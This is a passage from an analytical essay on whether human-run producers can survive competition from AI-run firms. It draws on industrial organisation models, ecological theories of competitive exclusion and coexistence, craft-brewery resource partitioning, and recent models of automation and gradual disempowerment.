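The worse firm is at a disadvantage because its rival's extra quality adds nothing to the cost of each claim. If the better firm had to employ more reviewers for every thousand claims, its unit cost would be higher, and the worse firm could undercut it among insurers who care less about mistakes. This may be an important difference between human-run and AI-run producers, since human review adds to the cost of every claim it improves, while developing a better AI system is mostly a fixed cost that a firm can spread over all the claims it handles.

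Fixed spending on quality can also keep a market concentrated as it grows. In a standard model where N identical firms choose how much to produce and buyers spend a total of S, each firm earns a profit of S/N² before paying its fixed cost F. Firms enter until this profit just covers F, so N = √(S/F). If F is $1 million, a market of $100 million has room for 10 firms and one of $400 million has room for 20. But a larger market makes it worth spending more on quality, and any firm that doesn't keep up loses its customers. If F rises to $4 million as the market quadruples, there is still room for only 10 firms.

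John Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost, because its size depends on competition and a firm cannot recover the money if it leaves the market. Shaked and Sutton (1987) used the idea in *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure* to analyse industries that must stay concentrated no matter how large the economy becomes.

Greater variety among buyers does not necessarily solve this. In *Natural Oligopoly with an Unlimited Number of Firms*, buyers differ enough in what they will pay for quality that more and more firms enter as the market grows, but the largest firm's share never falls below 58%, and the share of the top four approaches 99%. In a $1 billion market, that would leave about $10 million for all the other firms combined. A human-run producer could survive on part of that only if its fixed costs were very low.

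### Taste niches and human-origin niches

Whether a niche protects human-run producers depends on whether AI-run producers can serve it too. In a taste niche, buyers care about the product's style, language, location or subject. An AI-run producer can serve these buyers if doing so is profitable, for example by publishing crime novels set in Tasmania or settling claims for racehorse owners. In a human-origin niche, buyers pay for a person's involvement. An AI-run producer cannot supply a decision made by a person, even if it can copy every visible feature of the product.

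Matsumura and Matsushima show that a costlier firm can lose its taste niche when firms choose their own positions on Hotelling's line. As long as the cost gap Δ is below about 0.8t, both firms prefer opposite ends, because being far apart lets them charge more. Above that level, the cheaper firm does better by moving right next to its rival and taking every buyer at a price just below the rival's cost. The costlier firm would then prefer to move away, so no pair of positions is stable. In one possible outcome, both firms choose an end at random, and half the time they choose the same end and the costlier firm sells nothing. They suggest that some small firms that fail because they lack a niche may be unlucky rather than badly run.

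The costlier firm is safer if it can move off the end of the line, for example by catering to more extreme tastes than any buyer has. It moves further out as its disadvantage grows, and it keeps 28% of the market when Δ equals t. In the claims example, the AI-run firm would start to copy its rival once t fell below about $1.24. But if the reviewing firm's customers value having a person decide, the AI-run firm can copy it only by employing reviewers and letting them overrule the machine.

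One producer can also serve many taste niches at once. In Hottman and colleagues' data, the largest firm in a product group sold an average of 277 products and had 22% of sales. An AI-run producer could presumably offer far more products.

Human-origin niches also have weaknesses. Buyers must be able to tell who made the decision, but none of the self-published novels that Ginsburg and Dhillon studied disclosed whether it contained AI text. Enough buyers must also be willing to pay the extra cost. Even then, they may care only that a person performed the work, a preference that could keep people employed in firms that AI systems run.

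One way to tell the two kinds of niche apart is to ask whether buyers would still pay more for the human-run product if an AI-run rival offered an identical one. A local newspaper mostly fails this test, because its readers want news about their own town and many would not mind who wrote it. Suppose that 4,000 households pay $100 a year for a paper that costs $350,000 a year to produce. An AI-run publisher that already covers 500 other towns adds this one for $10,000 and charges $20 a year. If a quarter of the subscribers switch, the paper's revenue drops to $300,000, and it has to close or lay off reporters even though three quarters of its readers still prefer it. The paper might keep more subscribers by sending a reporter to meetings that nobody records, but the AI-run publisher could pay a freelancer to do the same.

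A wedding photographer is in a better position. If her fixed costs are $12,000 a year and each wedding brings in $1,500 after she pays for her time and travel, eight weddings cover her fixed costs. Some couples would probably still hire her even if a machine could take identical pictures, because they want a person there to calm their nerves and persuade a shy grandfather to join the group. This is a form of demand for human origin in which couples pay for her presence. As with the hairdressers, an AI-run agency could still make the decisions, including which pictures go in the album. She would remain a human-run producer only if enough couples also wanted her to make those decisions.

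A law firm that specialises in shipping disputes serves a taste niche, but an AI-run rival could add shipping law to its services. The clients also agree that quality means winning, so the firm with the largest budget for improving its system might take most of the work. As long as the human lawyers are better, the stakes protect them, because raising the chance of winning a $50 million claim by one percentage point is worth $500,000. If the AI-run firm becomes just as good, the specialists will keep only the clients who want a person to decide whether to settle and to answer for the advice. There may be quite a few such clients, because an extra $20,000 in fees is only 0.04% of a $50 million claim. A licensing rule that required a lawyer's signature on every filing would not be enough to keep the firm human-run.

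## Competitive exclusion and coexistence in ecology

A producer with higher costs can stay in business by selling a differentiated product, because it then doesn't depend on quite the same buyers as its rival. Ecologists have studied a similar problem in plants and animals for about a century. They have an exact condition for when two competitors can coexist, based on how large an advantage one has over the other and how much they rely on the same resources.

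### Gause's experiments

In experiments described in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Russian biologist Georgii Gause kept two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in small tubes and fed them the same quantity of bacteria each day. Each species multiplied when kept alone until its numbers levelled off. When Gause kept the two together, both grew until about the fifth day, when they were eating all the food. *P. aurelia* then gained at the expense of the larger *P. caudatum*. Whenever Gause repeated the experiment under these conditions, one species completely displaced the other.

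How fast this happened depended on how often places became free. Gause removed a tenth of the animals every day to count them, which left some food uneaten. *P. aurelia* could multiply about 40% faster, so it replaced its own losses and took part of its rival's share before the next removal. Contract renewals have a similar effect in a market.

Ecologists generalise the result as the competitive exclusion principle: two species that use the same resources in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. Gause's tubes contained only one niche. He pointed out that in nature a species may win in one niche and lose in the next, so closely related species can live side by side. He also found a pair that coexisted in the laboratory. *P. caudatum* survived alongside *P. bursaria*, which ate mainly yeast and left it most of the floating bacteria, according to the textbook figure Macmillan's *Competitive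 Exclusion or Coexistence?*

Different conditions could also produce a different winner. The bacteria in the first experiments released waste that slowed *P. caudatum*. In a 1935 study without those bacteria, Gause and two colleagues found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster but *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better, so the winner depended on whether fast growth or tolerance mattered more. Similarly, calling AI-run producers better competitors would be misleading without saying what they are better at.

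### When two competitors can coexist

Gause was testing equations that Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka had developed separately. For two species with abundances N₁ and N₂, they can take the form

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − α₂₁N₁ − α₂₂N₂)

Here r is how fast a species grows when nothing limits it, α₁₁ is how much each member of species 1 slows that species' growth, and α₁₂ is how much each member of species 2 slows it.

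Suppose species 2 has a lake to itself and grows until N₂ = 1/α₂₂. If a few members of species 1 then arrive, they multiply at the rate r₁(1 − α₁₂/α₂₂), which is positive only if α₁₂ is smaller than α₂₂. Likewise, species 2 can recover from near-extinction only if α₂₁ is smaller than α₁₁. If both conditions hold, each species limits itself more than it limits the other, and the two coexist. If only one holds, one species displaces the other. If neither holds, whichever species becomes common first keeps the other out.

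Human-run claims firms can survive only if an extra AI-run firm hurts other AI-run firms more than it hurts human-run ones. That is plausible if the AI-run firms mostly bid for insurers that choose on price alone, but not if every insurer chooses that way.

The exclusion principle makes it puzzling that so many competing species coexist in nature. In *The Paradox of the Plankton* (1961), the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked how dozens of species of floating algae can live in the same well-mixed water when they all need light and the same few nutrients. His main answer was that conditions change too often for any one species to finish displacing the others. So even when two competitors have coexisted for years, we still need to explain why and can't assume that both will last.

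Peter Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, describes another answer, neutral theory, which treats species as equally good competitors that use exactly the same resources. Their numbers drift at random until, one after another, they die out and new or immigrant species replace them. We can't tell from market shares alone whether human-run firms that now share a market with AI-run ones are secure in a niche, being slowly displaced, or drifting in this way.

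### Overlap and advantage

Chesson's own framework separates how far ahead one species is from how much it overlaps with the other. Two species coexist only if

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

Here κ is a species' average fitness, and ρ is the overlap in the resources the two species use, from 0 if they share none to 1 if they use the same resources in the same proportions. With an overlap of 0.5, one species can be up to twice as fit as the other without displacing it. The limit falls to about 11% fitter at an overlap of 0.9, and to about 1% at 0.99.

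Chesson calculates both quantities for a model by the ecologist Robert MacArthur, in which animals live on several kinds of food. A species' fitness is the most food it could take in, minus what it needs to keep its numbers steady, divided by its sensitivity to changes in the food supply. Suppose there are two foods, alike in supply and nutritional value. If one species eats them at rates a₁ and a₂, and the other at rates b₁ and b₂, their overlap is

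ρ = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / √[(a₁² + a₂²)(b₁² + b₂²)]

If one bird eats seeds twice as fast as insects and another does the reverse, their niche overlap ρ is 0.8, so they can coexist with one up to 25% fitter than the other. If one bird ate both foods twice as fast, it would be fitter, but ρ would stay the same.

In Gause's tubes, ρ was about 1. He estimated that *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as an equal volume of *P. aurelia*, but both ate the same bacteria, so any lasting advantage was enough for one species to displace the other.

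Fitness in MacArthur's model depends on what is left after a species has met its needs, so a fitness advantage of 11% differs from a cost gap of 1.11. The nearest equivalent for a firm is probably the margin between its unit cost and the most that buyers would pay. If insurers would pay at most $12 to have a claim processed, the reviewing firm has a margin of $1 and its rival has a margin of $2. The rival is then twice as fit although its costs are only 9% lower, and the reviewing firm survives only if the overlap is below 0.5. If insurers would pay up to $20, the margins are $9 and $10, and the reviewing firm survives at any overlap below 0.9.

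On this rough translation, cheaper AI could even help the reviewing firm. If every cost except the $1 for review fell almost to zero and insurers would still pay up to $12, the reviewing firm's margin would be about $11 and its rival's about $12, so the rival would be only 9% fitter. As in Hotelling's model, a growing cost gap need not hurt the reviewing firm.

### Subsidies, niches and recovery from rarity

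Chesson distinguishes two kinds of mechanism that help species coexist. Stabilising mechanisms reduce niche overlap, so that each species limits itself more than it limits the other. Equalising mechanisms reduce fitness differences between species. A predator that mostly eats the stronger competitor can be equalising, because that competitor then needs more food to replace the animals it loses. *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000) explains that equalising mechanisms matter for stable coexistence because a large fitness difference can cancel the effect of stabilising mechanisms.

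A subsidy for human review would be equalising, and demand from buyers who want a person to decide their claims would be stabilising. If overlap were complete, the subsidy would have to offset the AI-run firms' advantage exactly, and even then nothing would help human-run firms recover after a bad year. If overlap were 0.9, human-run firms could survive even if the subsidy left them up to 10% less fit than their rivals.

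Under Chesson's test, species coexist stably if each can recover after becoming rare, even if their numbers vary. In one of his simulations, two species fluctuate widely because the environment favours each at different times, but both keep recovering from low numbers.

Being rare could help or hurt human-run firms. The last few reviewing firms would share all the insurers who want human review. But they might struggle to find trained reviewers, so a group of firms that looks secure with 30% of the market could collapse if its share fell to 3%.

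### Breweries and resource partitioning

American brewing comes close to a real test of recovery from rarity. The industry had 43 firms in 1983, but more than 1,400 breweries were operating by mid-2000, almost all of the newcomers being microbreweries (Stanford GSB, 2002). The Richmond Fed reports 3,418 craft breweries in 2014, more than twice as many as five years earlier, and 615 openings that year. *The Craft Beer Revolution* (Swinnen, 2017) describes the same reversal internationally, after a century of consolidation had left a few multinationals in control of the market.

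The most influential explanation comes from organisational ecology, a branch of sociology that Michael Hannan and John Freeman founded in the 1970s. They argued that established organisations find it hard to change their basic form, so the mix of organisations in an economy changes mainly because some kinds open and others close. They also distinguished generalists, which serve many kinds of customer, from specialists. AcaWiki's *Niche width and the dynamics of organizational populations* summarises a study that predicted generalists would close more often than specialists when conditions change frequently and each change is brief, because specialists can survive short bad periods more easily than long ones.

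Glenn Carroll built on this work with a theory called resource partitioning. Large producers compete for the middle of the market, where most customers are and economies of scale matter most. While there are many large producers, some of the weaker ones serve less common tastes. As the largest drive out the rest, they concentrate on the middle and leave more of the edges to specialists, so winner-take-all competition in the middle can create niches around it.

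In a 2000 study summarised in AcaWiki's *Why the microbrewery movement?*, Carroll and Anand Swaminathan tested the theory with data on when American breweries opened and closed. They predicted that as market concentration rose, more specialists would open and fewer would close. They also predicted that among brewers competing on scale, a firm would be more likely to fail the smaller it was relative to its largest rivals. They report strong support for the theory.

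Carroll and Swaminathan's explanation also relies on the identity of the brewer. They treat contract brewers, which sell speciality beer but rent another company's equipment to make it, as a less authentic version of the microbrewery. If drinkers care who brewed the beer as well as how it tastes, a large company can't take over the niche just by copying the recipe. UC Davis' *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries* reports that Swaminathan warned successful microbrewers to be careful about expanding, since an authentic identity with local customers was a key part of their success.

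If the theory applies to AI, human-run firms might do better after a few AI-run giants have won the mass market than while hundreds of AI-run firms are still competing for customers. Rising concentration would then be a poor sign that human-run firms are about to disappear. But the giants would have to stay out of niche markets, either because small groups of customers were not worth serving or because those customers refused to buy from them.

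Market concentration may not fully explain the growth of craft beer. The United States legalised home brewing federally in 1978, and in the 1980s many states began to let pubs sell beer they brewed themselves. The number of small brewers could hardly have grown so much under the old rules, so it is difficult to tell how much of the growth came from large brewers neglecting unusual tastes.

Carroll, Dobrev and Swaminathan, in *Organizational processes of resource partitioning*, argue that market concentration helps specialists only under certain environmental and organisational conditions. Carroll and Kovács (2010), in *Niche width and scale in organizational competition*, built a computer model in which large organisations dominate when the advantages of scale are strong, while narrow specialists multiply when a different force favours them. The market splits into large organisations and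 specialists only when both forces are present. If AI gave producers great advantages of scale and nothing favoured specialists, large firms would dominate in this model.

Large brewers have also entered the craft niche. Coors launched Blue Moon in 1995, and Anheuser-Busch InBev bought the Chicago brewery Goose Island in 2011. Counts of craft breweries are an imperfect guide to this entry, because the Brewers Association excludes any brewery in which a non-craft drinks company controls 25% or more. A takeover can thus remove a brewery from the count without changing the beer. A brewery can also make almost 6 million barrels a year (about 186 million US gallons) and still qualify as craft. Because a village brewpub and a national brand each count as one brewery, the count can rise quickly while large brewers keep most of the sales.

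### How firms differ from species

Unlike a *Paramecium*, which can't change species, a firm that starts to lose can change its type or its market. Dobrev et al. studied American car makers' moves between market segments from 1895 to 1981 and found that the number of firms in a segment affected how likely those firms were to leave it. A human-run claims firm can likewise become AI-run by dismissing its reviewers.

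Firms can also switch from AI-run to human-run. An AI-run firm could hire reviewers and let them overrule the AI if enough insurers asked for it. Unlike an extinct species, human-run firms could then reappear even after the last one had closed, provided some people still knew how to judge a claim.

Firms can also create or destroy niches on purpose. An AI-run supplier could offer insurers a discount for sending it all their claims, leaving the reviewing firm with no customers even if some insurers preferred it for difficult cases. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process that nobody has to plan. As AI systems handle more of cultural life, people who avoid them may find it harder to take part, and some areas may become inaccessible without AI, much as people need lawyers to deal with the legal system. A human-run producer could then lose its niche even if its customers still liked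 its work.

Legislatures set many of the conditions in markets, as Gause did in his tubes, so they can change niche overlap (Chesson's ρ). A law requiring human review of every claim above $50,000 would immediately give human-run firms a niche, and repealing it could remove that niche just as quickly.

### Competition for land and energy

Producers that sell to different buyers may still compete for the same inputs. A potter and an AI company have no customers in common, but both may need electricity from the same grid. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, which could make necessities unaffordable even as the economy grew. If AI systems used these resources more efficiently, economic pressure would also favor moving the resources away from human uses. Gause quotes a similar idea from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who wrote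 that living things compete mainly for usable energy because the substances they need are abundant.

Chesson's condition doesn't cover this case if we measure overlap only by customers. In MacArthur's model, one food can replace another, so an animal that loses some of its seeds can eat more insects instead, but a potter can't replace the electricity for her kiln with more loyal customers.

This matters more for producers who need more of the input. Suppose a hair salon takes in $100,000 a year and spends $1,500 on electricity. If the price of electricity rose tenfold, the salon could cover the increase by raising its prices 13.5%. A potter who takes in $60,000 and spends $6,000 on electricity would have to raise hers by 90%. Her customers might stop buying her pots even if they still preferred them to machine-made ones, especially if their own electricity bills had also gone up.

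Gause kept the food supply fixed, but the supply of electricity can grow. A tenfold rise in its price would give companies a strong reason to build power stations, so the rise might not last, although hard limits on fuel, grid connections or sites could keep prices high for years. The supply of land is harder to increase. If land prices rise, a potter who owns her workshop doesn't have to pay a higher rent, but she gives up more money each year by not selling the site to someone who wants to build a data centre.

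Competitors can harm each other even when no resource runs out. Gause also grew two species of yeast together and found that they stopped growing while plenty of sugar remained, because the alcohol they produced killed the young buds. When the tubes had enough oxygen, one species made about 25% more alcohol for its volume and held back the other by the same proportion. Large numbers of AI-written books could have a similar effect in an online catalogue. If readers got tired of sorting through them and bought fewer books by authors they did not know, a new novelist could lose sales even if no reader chose an AI-written book instead.

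## What models of AI delegation assume about competition

A contest with a single winner and a market in which every seller keeps some customers look like opposites, but one formula describes both. Suppose a human-run producer and an AI-run one spend the same amount on a Tullock contest. A cost gap of g then makes the human-run producer 1/g times as effective as its rival, and its chance of winning is

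g^(−r) / (1 + g^(−r))

In Dixit and Stiglitz's market, the human-run producer earns g^(1−σ) times its rival's revenue, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between products. If r = σ − 1, the same expression gives its share of their combined revenue. This follows from simple algebra on the two formulas and is not a finding from AI research.

| Cost gap | r = 0.5 (σ = 1.5) | r = 2 (σ = 3) | r = 10 (σ = 11) | r = 50 (σ = 51) |
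|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 49% | 45% | 28% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 41% | 20% | 0.1% | practically 0% |
| 10 | 24% | 1% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

In the market, the human-run producer holds 45% of revenue, whereas in the contest it has a 45% chance of getting everything and a 55% chance of getting nothing. The difference matters a great deal to a single firm with rent to pay. It matters less to human-run producers as a group if there are many separate contests, since they would win about 450 of a thousand contracts.

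The human-run share depends on r multiplied by the natural logarithm of the cost gap. It falls to 10% when this product reaches 2.2, which takes a gap of 1.25 at r = 10, 3 at r = 2 and 81 at r = 0.5. A large enough cost gap therefore makes the human-run share very small even when products are moderately differentiated. At the median elasticity that Hottman and colleagues found for supermarket goods, the share is 43% with a gap of 1.1 but only 0.1% with a gap of 10. Even in the product groups where shoppers switched least readily, a gap of 10 would reduce it to 5%.

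Gradual selection follows the same formula. If human-run and AI-run producers each start with half the market, t years of selection at intensity s have the same effect as one contest with r = s × t. Twenty years at an intensity of 0.5 would leave human-run producers with 28% of the market if the gap were 1.1, as in the table.

The formula doesn't cover Hotelling's market, where the difference in dollars matters rather than the ratio. It also leaves out buyers who refuse to deal with AI-run producers at any price. If these buyers accounted for 5% of spending, the human-run share could not fall below 5% as long as some human-run producer could survive on that revenue. To show that competition displaces human-run producers, a model therefore needs a cost gap, a value for r and a reason why no such group of buyers exists. Published models of AI delegation mostly address other questions.

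### Too much automation without any failures

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how competition could make firms replace more workers than is good even for the firms' owners. In its basic model, N identical firms sell the same product, and none goes out of business. Each firm chooses the fraction a of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves v, the worker's wage minus the cost of the AI. But each task is harder to automate than the last, so the next task also has an integration cost of b × a.

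Workers who lose their jobs also buy less. Suppose that the industry loses ℓ in sales for every task that a firm automates. The firms share sales equally, so the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N of this loss, and it stops automating when

v − ℓ/N = b × a

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and stop when v − ℓ = b × a. Competition therefore raises the automated fraction by

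ℓ(1 − 1/N)/b

More competitors make this worse because each firm bears a smaller part of the loss it causes.

For illustration, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that AI costs 30% of the wage and that workers spend half their income on the industry's product and recover 30% of lost wages elsewhere. With a wage of $100 per task, v is $70 and ℓ is $35. If b is also $100, the model gives the following results.

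| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Profit gained per task in the firm | Workers' income compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.13 | 75.5% |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4.59 | 63.3% |
| 7 | 65% | $1.63 | 54.5% |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | 51% |

With very many firms, workers lose almost half their income to automation and owners gain nothing. Owners can't avoid this even if they foresee it, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do.

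The firms can even end up worse off than before. Suppose that AI costs $80 per task and is free to integrate, while each automated task still costs the industry $35 in sales. One of seven firms saves $20 by automating a task and bears only $5 of the lost sales, so all seven automate everything and each loses $15 per task. If one firm kept its workers while the other six automated, its profit would fall by $30 per task and each rival's by $10. Its survival would depend on how large a fall in profit it could absorb. The model explains why a firm would be tempted to automate, but it does not show that a firm that resists must close.

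Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several assumptions. If AI also produces more per task than a worker, firms automate further to take customers from each other, but because they all do so, none gains any. Falling wages reduce the incentive to automate, but they remove the problem only if they fall to the cost of AI. Free entry doesn't generally solve it either, since each firm that enters still bears only part of the loss. In a special case with no integration costs, the threat of automation can keep new firms out, because one more firm would lead the whole industry to automate everything, making entry unprofitable. The existing firms then keep their workers and their high profits.

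The paper discusses differentiated products only informally. It argues that a firm ignores losses in the part of the market it does not serve, so automation stays excessive unless one firm has the whole market. A niche would then do little to protect jobs, because when a small specialist dismissed workers, nearly all of the lost spending would be lost by other firms. A monopolist would automate least. But a monopolist in one industry would still ignore the sales that other industries lose when its dismissed workers spend less, so the model is a weak argument for letting one firm win everything.

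A tax on each automated task, equal to the part of the loss that falls on rivals, would correct the problem. With seven firms and the figures in the table, the tax would be $30 per task and would reduce automation from 65% to 35%. A universal basic income would support workers' living standards but would not change any firm's reason to automate. It could also make the problem worse, because higher demand could attract more firms.

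The most serious objection is that total spending may not fall. Workers' lost wages become profits, and if owners save them, interest rates may fall until somebody else borrows and spends the money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this for an economy without frictions, but argue that spending does fall when interest rates are already near zero or when dismissed workers can't borrow against future earnings. If dismissed workers find better-paid jobs, the result reverses and firms automate too little.

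The model covers jobs but doesn't show whether people keep control. A firm could automate 65% of its tasks while people made every consequential decision, or keep all its workers and let AI tell them what to do. The model is more relevant to the influence premise, because it gives a reason wages, and the consumer influence that depends on them, might shrink even though every firm survives. The cost of reviewing AI's work matters more for control. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a working paper by Bastani and Cachon, which finds that as AI becomes more reliable, paying people enough to get them to check it properly becomes prohibitively expensive.

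### When AI-run firms stop competing hard

A producer with higher costs can survive more easily if its rivals keep prices high, as AI-run firms might. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models an industry in which every firm lets an AI system choose its business model. Each system forecasts the results of a huge but finite set of options over a limited period and picks the one with the best forecast. It then updates its forecasts using the actual results of that choice, but gets no information about the options it did not pick.

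Under these assumptions, the industry almost certainly settles into something close to a self-confirming equilibrium. Each firm acts on its system's forecasts, which are nearly right about the results of the options the firm chooses but can stay badly wrong about options it hasn't tried. The proof relies on the favorable assumption that each AI system starts with a set of theories that includes one matching the results it will see.

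The paper illustrates this with two firms that have unit costs of $10 and can choose low, medium or high output. If both choose low output, the price is $55 and each earns $1,013. A firm that switched to medium output while its rival stayed low would earn $1,125. If both chose medium, they would earn $900 each, which is the usual prediction for two competing firms. But the systems start with profit forecasts of $837 for low output, $778 for medium and $534 for high, so both choose low. The price is then usually $55, which makes low output look even better, and neither system learns that switching would be more profitable. The firms end up with a cartel's profits without any agreement between them.

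The outcome in this example depends heavily on the starting forecasts. If they had favoured medium output, the same process could have settled there. The theorem establishes that the market settles, but it doesn't guarantee high profits.

The model includes no human-run firm, but its prices suggest how one too small to affect them might do. At $55, such a firm could cover unit costs 5.5 times those of its AI-run rivals. At the medium-output price of $40, it could cover costs four times theirs, and at the high-output price of $10, it could not survive if its costs were any higher than theirs. Its chances would depend on how hard the two AI-run firms competed, even though the market was equally concentrated in all three cases. The paper leaves open whether AI-run incumbents would learn to coordinate against newcomers, which would make entry much harder.

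In the model, a manager can still add a business model that the AI system's catalogue lacks. This restarts the learning process and may lead to something better, but it may also end a profitable arrangement with rivals. A manager who thinks the industry has at most an even chance of returning to high profits will never take that risk. Where profits are high, people may therefore leave their remaining authority unused because they are doing well, even though no competitor forces them to. The argument that competition removes human control does not cover this possibility, and fiercer competition might even make it less likely.

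The paper assumes that people can recognise gaps in their own understanding in a way that current AI cannot. Part of its evidence is a 2023 comparison in which AI systems did much worse than people on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. That comparison is out of date, since the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model had scored 97.5% on the original version of the benchmark. A high score on puzzles doesn't prove that AI can invent a new kind of business, but if AI can, the manager no longer has a special role in the paper's model.

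### Simulated populations without human-run rivals

Evolutionary simulations let some kinds of competitor spread at the expense of others, so they may seem better suited to the question. *Do AI agents trump human agency?* (Astobiza, 2025) simulates four types of artificial agent: cooperators, defectors, free riders and "super-reciprocators", which amplify cooperation. Cooperation lasted only when the supply of resources exceeded 6 on the simulation's scale. Sparse populations tended towards consensus, and dense ones towards fragmentation and competition. A measure of how closely the agents' behaviour converged stayed between 0.28 and 0.37.

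In *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, an account of the project for general readers, Astobiza takes the results as a sign that human agency shrinks as artificial agents get better at coordinating. The simulation cannot show this, because it models cooperation among machines under scarcity, and none of its four types represents a person or a human-run organisation. Astobiza links the results to human agency by analogy, using the example of hiring software that filters applicants by fixed criteria. To test displacement, the simulation would need human-run competitors, a difference in cost or performance, and a rule for how that difference affects who spreads.

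Hintze (2024) includes players who use AI agents in a public goods game. Each player can contribute to a common pot that grows and is then shared by everyone, so a player can benefit from other people's contributions without making any. Hintze compares AI agents that must always cooperate, agents whose willingness to cooperate evolves under the players' control, and agents that copy the players. Only the copying agents made cooperation possible when the pot grew less, possibly because players who cooperate then get some cooperation back, while selfish players meet agents as selfish as themselves.

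Players and AI agents don't compete to replace each other in this game, so it doesn't show which would survive. But as in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, what evolves depends on the rules, which an institution could choose in this game.

### Human judgement inside a single institution

People can also lose control inside an institution that has no rivals. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models a government that pays more attention to visible crises than to slow, serious risks. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive beside AI, so the government delegates more. Officials then lose the skill to challenge AI decisions, which leads to more delegation. If C is this human capacity, it changes each year according to

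C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)

Here D is the fraction of decisions the government delegates, and U is 1 if officials don't use their capacity and 0 if they do. If the government delegates every decision and officials don't use their capacity, that capacity shrinks by 17% a year and halves in under four years.

Sahoo assumes that capacity becomes practically impossible to rebuild below some threshold, and finds that the government reaches it in 15 to 20 years. With slower rates of loss it takes 40 to 50 years, and with faster ones 8 to 12. All three versions reach the threshold, which Sahoo regards as evidence that the result is robust. But nothing in the equation can raise C, so any steady delegation must eventually bring it down to any threshold above zero. The decline therefore follows from the model's assumptions, and the three versions differ only in how long it takes.

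If training restored 5% of the missing capacity each year, capacity would level off at 23% of its original level instead of falling to zero, even with full delegation and no use. Sahoo would answer that an institution under pressure won't pay for the training, and proposes constitutionally protected budgets for long-term work. The dispute is then about whether anyone would keep funding human expertise, which can't be determined from the equation.

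The historical evidence is weak too. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of total federal spending. That description can't be right, because the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. The fall in dollars might still show that governments neglect prevention after a crisis, but AI could hardly have caused most of it.

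*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) assumes the opposite, that some decisions will always need a person. In this model of a single firm, AI reduces the time a manager spends on each worker, but only down to a floor, which limits how many workers one manager can supervise. If each worker takes up 10% of a manager's time today and the floor is 2%, AI could let a manager supervise up to 50 people instead of 10. A firm with 1,000 workers would then need 20 managers instead of 100.

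Farach assumes the floor rather than measuring it. The paper cites a benchmark in which AI models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21.0% when it would emerge after substantial further work. People may be hardest to replace in decisions of the second kind, although Farach says the benchmark does not show how high the floor is.

Adding a rival to Farach's model shows why competition would matter. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year and a manager $100,000, and an AI-run rival does equally good work with the same number of workers but no managers. A firm with 20 managers then has a cost gap of 1.04. The formula for shares gives it 47% of the two firms' revenue at the median supermarket elasticity, but it would have only a 12% chance of winning a contest at r = 50. With 100 managers the gap would be 1.2, so AI that saves managers' time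 could make it cheaper to keep the remaining managers in charge.

The rival might not do equally good work. *When Task Structure Is Ignored* models an organisation under pressure from its board and from markets to adopt AI quickly. The organisation must divide its resources between making delegation possible and understanding and redesigning its tasks. If delegation outpaces the work on tasks, hidden risks build up until management imposes tighter controls, and the organisation achieves little despite its activity. In the model, the benefits often peak at an intermediate level of delegation. If this is true of real firms, strong selection would favour moderate delegation over full delegation, although moderate delegation could still include some of the most consequential decisions.

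### Where the models get their results

None of these models includes human-run and AI-run producers that have different costs and compete for the same buyers. The AI race model of Armstrong and colleagues has a single winner, but its teams differ in capability and precautions, not in whether people run them. The table labels a result "derived" if it follows from choices or interactions in the model, and "assumed" if it is built into the model's setup.

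| Model | Who competes, and how | Niche for human-run producers | Derived or assumed | Jobs or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Identical firms that share sales equally | None; differentiated products discussed informally | Derives excessive replacement of workers, but no firm fails | Jobs |
| *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* | AI-run firms that choose business models | None, though high prices could shelter one | Assumes delegation; derives lock-in, sometimes with high profits | Control |
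| Astobiza | Four types of artificial agent under scarcity | None | Derives patterns of cooperation; displacement of people is an analogy | Control, by analogy |
| Hintze | Players in a public goods game who use AI agents | Not applicable | Derives when cooperation spreads; no displacement | Neither |
| Sahoo | No rival institutions; human deliberation against faster AI | None | Assumes that human capacity can only fall; derives the timing | Control |
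| Farach | No rivals; one firm | Not applicable | Assumes that some decisions need a person; derives how many managers remain | Mainly managers' jobs and pay |
| *When Task Structure Is Ignored* | No modelled rivals; one organisation under market pressure | Not applicable | Derives that delegation can go too far to be useful | Delegation and its benefits |

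## Rising concentration and what it shows

The largest firms in most American industries have a bigger share of sales than they did in the early 1980s. This would support the selection premise if they gained that share because small disadvantages now lose a firm more sales than they used to. But large firms can also grow by buying their rivals or by making it harder for new firms to enter. If that explains the rise, a slightly less efficient human-run producer might be in no more danger than before.

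### Superstar firms

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues measured concentration with the five-yearly US Economic Census. Their data cover 676 industries with about 80% of the country's employment, mostly from 1982 to 2012. The four largest firms' share of their industry's sales rose every five years by an average of 2.3 percentage points in retailing, 1.0 in manufacturing and about 0.8 in services. These firms' share of employment rose more slowly.

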